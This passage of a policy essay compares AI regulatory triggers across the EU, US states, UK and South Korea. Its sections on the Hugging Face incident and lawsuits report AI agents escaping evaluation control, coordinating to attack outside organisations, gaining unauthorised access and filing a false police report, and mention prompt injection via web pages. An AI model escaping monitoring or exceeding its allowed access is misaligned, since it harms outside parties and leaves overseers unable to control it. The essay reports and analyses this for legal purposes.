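A trigger based on the model doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because legislators can still tie the duties to the model's release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU. Zhang argues that these definitions create a loophole, since a company may have no duties for a dangerous model it never releases.

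However, Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of the model. That wording would be odd if the Act didn't cover development at all, though a company could reply that it refers to further work on a model already on sale. Recital 97 also supports wide coverage, because it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a recital can only help to interpret an Act and can't override its definitions.

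Whether the EU AI Act covers the Hugging Face incident may depend on which models took part. OpenAI's evaluation included several, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. A model already on the EU market stays under the Act when its developer tests it again in-house. An incident involving only unreleased models would be much harder to fit under the Act. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about this incident.

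The Commission has been requesting information from providers, which it can do without first settling how far the Act reaches. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

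In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying that report, adds that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Anthropic case concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

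By late November, the Commission had asked the two companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers still disagree about whether the Act applies. If a company refused to answer, arguing that its model was never on the market, the EU's Court of Justice might have to decide.

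American state laws come closer to regulating development. Zhang notes that Illinois lists development among the activities that trigger its law, while California counts retraining towards its compute threshold. But the main disclosure duties still apply when a developer deploys a model. The states deal with risks before deployment less directly, by requiring companies to assess their internal use of models and, in Illinois, to undergo annual audits.

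### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. It doesn't cite SB 53, the law for frontier developers that the state has had since January. SB 53 could still support the state's case, because the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base a claim on the breach of another statute.

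SB 53 does not clearly cover this incident. It treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face attack. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the state can prove that this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The usual remedy under SB 53 is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but according to Boone, Attorney General Rob Bonta is also asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

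Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replies that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

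Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) points to other cases of AI agents acting without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

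These general laws apply regardless of how much compute a model required, what it is used for, or whether anyone has released it, so they are useful where the specific rules leave a gap. But a legal standard such as "nuisance" doesn't specify how a developer should isolate its agents during an evaluation, and a judge will decide what the developer should have done only after something has gone wrong.

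### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

A function-based law can also miss a service that millions of people use if legislators describe the function too narrowly. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 puts most of its duties on search engines and on services where users can encounter content from other users. It also has rules for sites that publish pornography. The bill's drafters were thinking mainly of social networks and search engines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while the bill was still before Parliament.

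In a November 2024 open letter, the regulator Ofcom said the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, or if it searches several websites or databases. A chatbot that does neither, and answers a single user only from its training, may fall outside the Act. A teenager could therefore have the same harmful conversation with two chatbots, and the Act might cover only the one that can search the web.

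The gap mattered in early 2026, when people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where users were sharing the images. But it said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because of how the Act applies to chatbots. In February, the government announced that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content.

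Skype fell outside a definition that had worked when lawmakers wrote it. The British gap existed from the start, because chatbots put content in front of people, as social networks do, but without involving other users. A duty on anyone whose service supplies content to the public would have covered both social networks and chatbots. A compute threshold would have been a poor substitute, since a companion app can encourage self-harm even with a fairly weak model.

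### Weak models in important services

The small hiring model is dangerous partly because it isn't very good. It has learned to score applicants higher when they resemble past employees, and an employer relies on it anyway. Compute and capability thresholds can't identify this danger, because they are meant to cover models that do difficult things well.

Regulators may not be able to catch such failures later through incident reports. Meyers and colleagues found a gap in the AI Act's reporting rules that affects general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold and the systems built on them.

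| Who learns of a serious incident | Duty to report it under the EU rules |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes, normally within 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Yes, without undue delay |
| Provider of a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold | No specific duty |
| Provider of a system that isn't high-risk | Only if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk |

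A general chatbot that people ask for medical advice could run on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. If someone with a serious infection dies after the chatbot calls their rash harmless, the model's provider has no specific duty to report the death. General product-safety law requires the chatbot's provider to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that the chatbot endangers health, but a provider that regards the death as a fluke might not report it.

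The Act also does little to make companies tell each other about incidents. A model provider that learns of a dangerous fault doesn't have to warn the firms that built other products on the same model, even if the model is above the threshold. Those firms don't have to tell the model provider about serious incidents in their own products either.

Meyers and colleagues accept that legislators may have left out providers below the threshold to limit the burden on them and to make the party with the best information responsible. That is a reasonable argument against making a small company monitor all its customers, but a weaker one against making it pass on a report of a death. If three apps built on one model each have a fatal incident, the model's provider may be the only one able to see the connection.

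### Specialised biology models

A biology model can do difficult things well and still fall below the thresholds. The largest version of Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 2% of California's, but 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order.

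Evo 2 isn't the dangerous model in the fourth test case. Its developers chose to leave viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data so that it would be less useful for designing them. The EU's and California's compute thresholds wouldn't have required this, and another group could include those viruses and still be below both thresholds.

A lower threshold for biology would cover that group, but it would also cover Evo 2. Two models can use the same amount of compute, one for research on wheat and the other for research on human viruses. Legislators could distinguish them better by their training data.

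### Many agents and many users

Thresholds also apply to models one at a time, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents jointly reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator.

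Testing a single agent would probably have underestimated what the group could do. Training compute doesn't reflect group size either, since it is the same whether a developer runs one copy of the model or ten thousand. But these agents ran on some of OpenAI's most advanced models, so their success is good evidence that many strong agents can achieve more than one can, and much weaker evidence that many small models would be dangerous together.

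Developers can test groups of their own agents before release, but it is less clear who should test a group that a customer assembles from several companies' models, each below the threshold. None of those companies chose the combination, and the customer may not count as a model provider.

Harm can also come from the number of people who depend on one system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The damage was so great because many organisations used the same product. If thousands of clinics used one small model to sort referrals, a bad update could delay patients at all of them on the same day.

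Function-based law handles this only a little better. It could impose duties on the model's provider and on every clinic, but each clinic would assess its own risk, and the danger is that all of them fail together. The EU has addressed this problem in finance by letting supervisors directly oversee technology companies that many banks rely on. The Commission can use the number of business users as one criterion for designating an AI model as a systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose.

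### The four test cases

The table applies each trigger on its own. "Covered" means some safety duties would apply, even if they don't address the main danger.

| Test case | Function trigger | Compute trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hiring model | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| General chatbot asked for medical advice | Probably missed as a source of medical advice | Covered if the model is large enough | Covered if the model is capable enough |
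| Unreleased frontier model | Missed | Covered in California, disputed in the EU | Covered only if someone tests it and the law includes unreleased models |
| Specialised biology model | Missed | Missed without a lower threshold for biology | Covered only if the tests suit it |

The function trigger probably misses the chatbot because the provider disclaims medical use, even though medical advice is a sensitive function. At least eight American states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, partly because they believe it gives dangerous medical advice. A compute or capability trigger may cover the same chatbot, but the duties that follow mostly concern catastrophic risks such as weapons and loss of control. A provider could meet them all and still have a chatbot that mistakes a serious infection for a harmless rash.

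The biology model's function is research, which isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The capability trigger should suit this model best, since the danger lies in what it can do, but many existing tests are designed for chatbots and measure how much a model helps someone with little training. The biology model can't explain anything to a beginner, so it could score close to zero on such a test and still be very useful to a virologist.

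If a developer's duties begin only when an evaluation shows that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability, they come too late to make the evaluation itself safe. To learn whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, a developer has to let it try, usually with its safeguards off. OpenAI's agents were undergoing a test of this kind when they attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation can therefore be the most dangerous thing a developer does with an unreleased model.

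## Could obligations attach to companies, or to several triggers at once?

A law could place safety obligations on the company developing a model, since the company exists before anyone uses the model or knows what it can do. The company would then already have duties when it prepares to test an unreleased model's hacking skills. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose this approach for frontier companies and leave specialised software, such as programs that process insurance claims, to other laws.

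### A trigger based on research spending

Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It defines this as work on models trained on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level or better. The $1 billion threshold is only an example, and legislators could choose to count only spending on computing.

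The law could then regulate anything the company does that creates frontier risks, including how it vets staff and who may change its internal safety rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't recommend particular duties, partly because they may disagree with each other. The options they list range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

They expect a company trigger to need less updating than a compute threshold. The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do, and a legislator with no technical training can follow which companies spend the most.

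Some risks also come from models working together. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Testers who examined each one separately might find little to worry about, but the agent could query the weaker model. Whether it can depends on the company's access controls. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditors can reach the wrong conclusion if they examine one component and treat it as the whole. Their paper isn't independent support, since Ball and Ramakrishnan are among its many contributors.

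A company trigger also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models. California's SB 53 requires a report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one, and it leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it has found in any of its models, and report major decisions in between.

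Companies would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one wouldn't bring them under the law. They might still prefer not to know, since a finding they had to disclose could delay a profitable release.

### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. American drug law mostly regulates one product at a time. Developing a drug takes years, the process changes little from year to year, and once a pill leaves the factory, the company rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. American law therefore regulates banks largely as institutions.

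They think a widely used AI system is more like a bank's services. Attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and some hide instructions in web pages to trick an agent into revealing its user's private information. The developer has to keep watching for these attacks after release, so its procedures matter as much as the model it first released.

This comparison works well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but less well for one that anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't withdraw them or change their safeguards, and better procedures at the company will do little to make those copies safer. A downloadable model is more like a drug on the pharmacy shelf, which is a reason to check it thoroughly before release.

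### Small firms, spin-offs and the spending proxy

The most obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to divide the spending. A developer with a $1.4 billion research budget could set up two companies with $700 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, ask whether companies are under common control. A sham division would probably be conspicuous because so few companies work at the frontier.

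A genuine spin-off is harder to cover. If several researchers leave to found a company with its own investors, nobody controls both firms, and the new one may spend far less than $1 billion while building on what its founders learned. The specialised biology model raises the same problem, because the research group that trained it has never had a budget near the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They still think it would be necessary, because the most advanced systems would bring risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure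 harder to attack.

Spending is also a proxy, and a fairly loose one, because it doesn't distinguish between a company that spends $1 billion well and one that wastes it. Somebody has to decide whether to count a researcher's salary when she spends half her time on frontier models, or a data centre that also serves customers. Similar questions make training compute hard to count, though accountants have more practice with them. The sample definition also mentions deep neural networks and human-level ability, so it still contains assumptions about the technology.

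*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found developer-level thresholds generally undesirable. That judgement is persuasive for thresholds based on revenue or headcount, because a huge retailer may do no frontier research while a small laboratory does little else. It is less persuasive for a threshold based on spending on frontier research, which would exclude the retailer, although neither kind of threshold would cover the biology group.

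### Activities and entities in finance

Financial regulators have argued for years about whether to regulate activities, such as lending, or entities, such as banks. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) of the Bank for International Settlements try to settle what the two terms mean by classifying rules according to what they constrain. An activity-based rule constrains one activity on its own, while an entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities within one firm.

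Some mortgage rules are activity-based. If a regulator caps home loans at 80% of a property's value, nobody may lend more than $400,000 on a $500,000 house. An official can check this from the loan and the valuation alone. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based. It is set as a share of all the bank's assets, weighted by risk, so an official needs to see the whole balance sheet to check it.

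Borio and colleagues would regulate an activity if the danger comes from its disruption and a rule can control that danger without reference to anything else the firm does. They would regulate the entity if the danger comes from the failure of a firm that combines activities. For example, a bank that borrows money it must repay on demand and lends it out for 30 years can collapse even if every loan is sound. Entity-based rules are therefore at the core of financial regulation, even though their ultimate purpose is to keep activities such as lending and payments going.

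The principle transfers fairly well to AI. An employer can harm applicants with a biased ranking tool whatever else the employer does, and a regulator can examine the ranking on its own. But at a frontier developer, the danger may come from the combination of a capable agent, a careless access rule and a disloyal employee. The principle also suggests how to deal with the biology group. Training a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses is a single activity, so a rule could describe it and apply to anyone who does it, however small their budget.

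The analogy with banks is limited because economists have long studied bank failures and know which combinations of activities cause them, while nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI developers fail. An AI regulator could therefore say that risks combine inside a company, but not how much.

Borio and colleagues also argue that fair regulation can treat competitors differently, contrary to the common view. A company that handles most of a country's payments can do more damage than a small rival, so they would regulate it more strictly even under an activity-based rule. They think activity rules are a natural start for technology giants that move into finance, but usually not enough. These companies may have to put their financial business into a separate subsidiary, so that regulators can supervise it without imposing banking rules on a search engine. Legislators could ask a conglomerate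 to do the same with its frontier AI laboratory, although separating a model from the products that run on it would be difficult.

They recommend combining both kinds of rule where each covers the other's weaknesses. For example, a limit on mortgages and a capital requirement both protect against a housing crash, so one may still work if the other fails.

### Compute and revenue in three American states

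California, New York and Illinois all combine a compute threshold with a company revenue threshold. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the 10^26 threshold. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it.

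The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* sets different duties for the two groups, and an analysis for the California State Assembly states the deadline for reporting incidents.

| Duty under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
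| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

These duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain causes count, such as a model giving expert-level help with weapons or escaping its developer's control.

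When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the act's test for a large developer was close to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. It covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on the computing to train such models. Later amendments replaced this with a revenue test of $500 million, as in California. Revenue is easier to check, because companies already report it for other purposes, but it has less to do with frontier research. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

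Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which neither of the other two states requires. This is an entity-based duty in Borio and colleagues' sense, since the auditor can look at how the company's safety procedures work together.

The revenue test mainly protects start-ups from paperwork. Because it uses the previous year's figures, it also gives a fast-growing company some time to prepare. A developer that earned $200 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 doesn't count as a large developer under California law until January 2027, even if its model was among the world's most capable throughout 2026.

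### Parallel tracks in the EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act has separate triggers for uses and for models, so a company can have either set of duties or both. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model builds and sells a recruitment tool with it, the company will have systemic-risk duties for the model and high-risk duties for the tool. Neither trigger depends on the company's size, so even a start-up with no revenue takes on the systemic-risk duties when its general-purpose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold.

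South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses three kinds of trigger. The first is how a system is used. A system counts as "high-impact" if it serves a listed field, such as energy, health care, hiring or lending, and could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Businesses that provide such a system must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records.

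Under the Korean Act, compute triggers separate duties to assess and reduce a system's risks throughout its life and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act's implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, but the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of serious and widespread effects. These extra conditions make the Korean trigger narrower than California's, and a developer may not be able to tell from compute alone whether it has to comply.

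The Act uses company size for a more limited purpose. A foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if its total revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services exceeds 10 billion won, or it has at least a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

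### Companies bound by name

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI because they agreed to it, and it has no threshold. Their executives and President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole arrangement. These controls are close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan mean by regulating a company's conduct, and they apply during training, before a model has any users.

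An accord that names companies avoids arguments about compute and revenue, but companies can stay outside it by not signing. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, yet neither company signed it. A new company that reaches the frontier next year won't be bound unless it chooses to join.

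The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible future laws. The original text had no deadlines either. In December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

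The accord could still be useful if it gets auditors into companies sooner than a law would, since Illinois won't require audits until 2028. But a company can legally ignore its auditor's findings unless a statute requires it to act on them.

### Both tests or either test

A law that combines two tests can require a company to meet both, or apply when it meets either. Suppose that each test, used alone, misses 10% of the developers that ought to be covered, and that the errors are independent. A both-test law then misses every developer that fails at least one test:

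1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, or 19%.

If two independent tests each miss 10% of dangerous developers, a law that covers developers who meet either test misses only 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). If each test also wrongly covers 20% of harmless developers, that law wrongly covers 36% of them, while a law that covers only developers who meet both tests wrongly covers 4%. Real tests aren't independent, since companies with high revenue can afford larger training runs, so the actual differences would be smaller.

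Four invented companies illustrate what this means for the tests in use or under discussion. A start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but has revenue of $40 million and spends $700 million a year on research. A retailer has revenue of $80 billion and uses only a small forecasting model. An efficient laboratory has revenue of $900 million and spends $1.5 billion on frontier research, but trained its best model with only 6 × 10^25 operations. A biology group is small by all these measures.

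| Company | Over 10^26 operations *and* $500 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations *or* $500 million in revenue | Over $1 billion in frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Retailer | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Efficient laboratory | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Biology group | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A law that applied to any company meeting either a compute test or a revenue test would absurdly require the retailer to write a plan for catastrophic AI risks. Revenue isn't a sign of danger, so it makes sense only as a way to exempt companies that another test already covers. Research spending is a better candidate to pair with compute in an either-test law. A statute that applied above 10^26 operations *or* $1 billion in frontier research spending would cover the start-up and the efficient laboratory but not the retailer.

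SB 53 softens the harshest effect of requiring both tests by keeping some duties for developers that meet only the compute test. The start-up must still report critical safety incidents in California, although it doesn't have to publish a safety framework. The efficient laboratory has no duties under SB 53 because its model is below the compute threshold, and adding a revenue requirement can't bring in a company that the compute test excludes.

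### Overlapping duties

A developer that operates across these jurisdictions will have to comply with several of these laws at once. After a serious incident, it might have to notify New York within 72 hours, California within 15 days and the European Commission without undue delay. Each authority defines a serious incident differently, so the company may spend the first day working out whom to notify while it is still trying to stop the model.

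Some duplication is useful because two auditors may find different faults, just as a mortgage limit and a capital rule can catch different mistakes. Reporting the same facts on three forms only adds expense, and legislators can avoid much of this by accepting documents prepared under each other's laws. SB 53 lets developers include the required information in a larger publication, such as the system cards many already publish.

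Responsibility is a harder problem, because several companies can each fulfil their own duties without anyone preventing the harm. Suppose a laboratory updates the general-purpose model behind a recruitment tool, and the tool starts to mark down older applicants. The laboratory tested the update for dangerous abilities, as the rules for models with systemic risk require, but had no reason to test it on job applications. The software firm that sells the tool tested it thoroughly with the previous version of the model. The supermarket that uses the tool followed the instructions. In a dispute, each could blame the other two. A law with several triggers therefore has to cover handovers between companies as well as each company's own duties. Here, it could require the laboratory to announce significant changes in advance and the software firm to retest the tool before switching to the new version.
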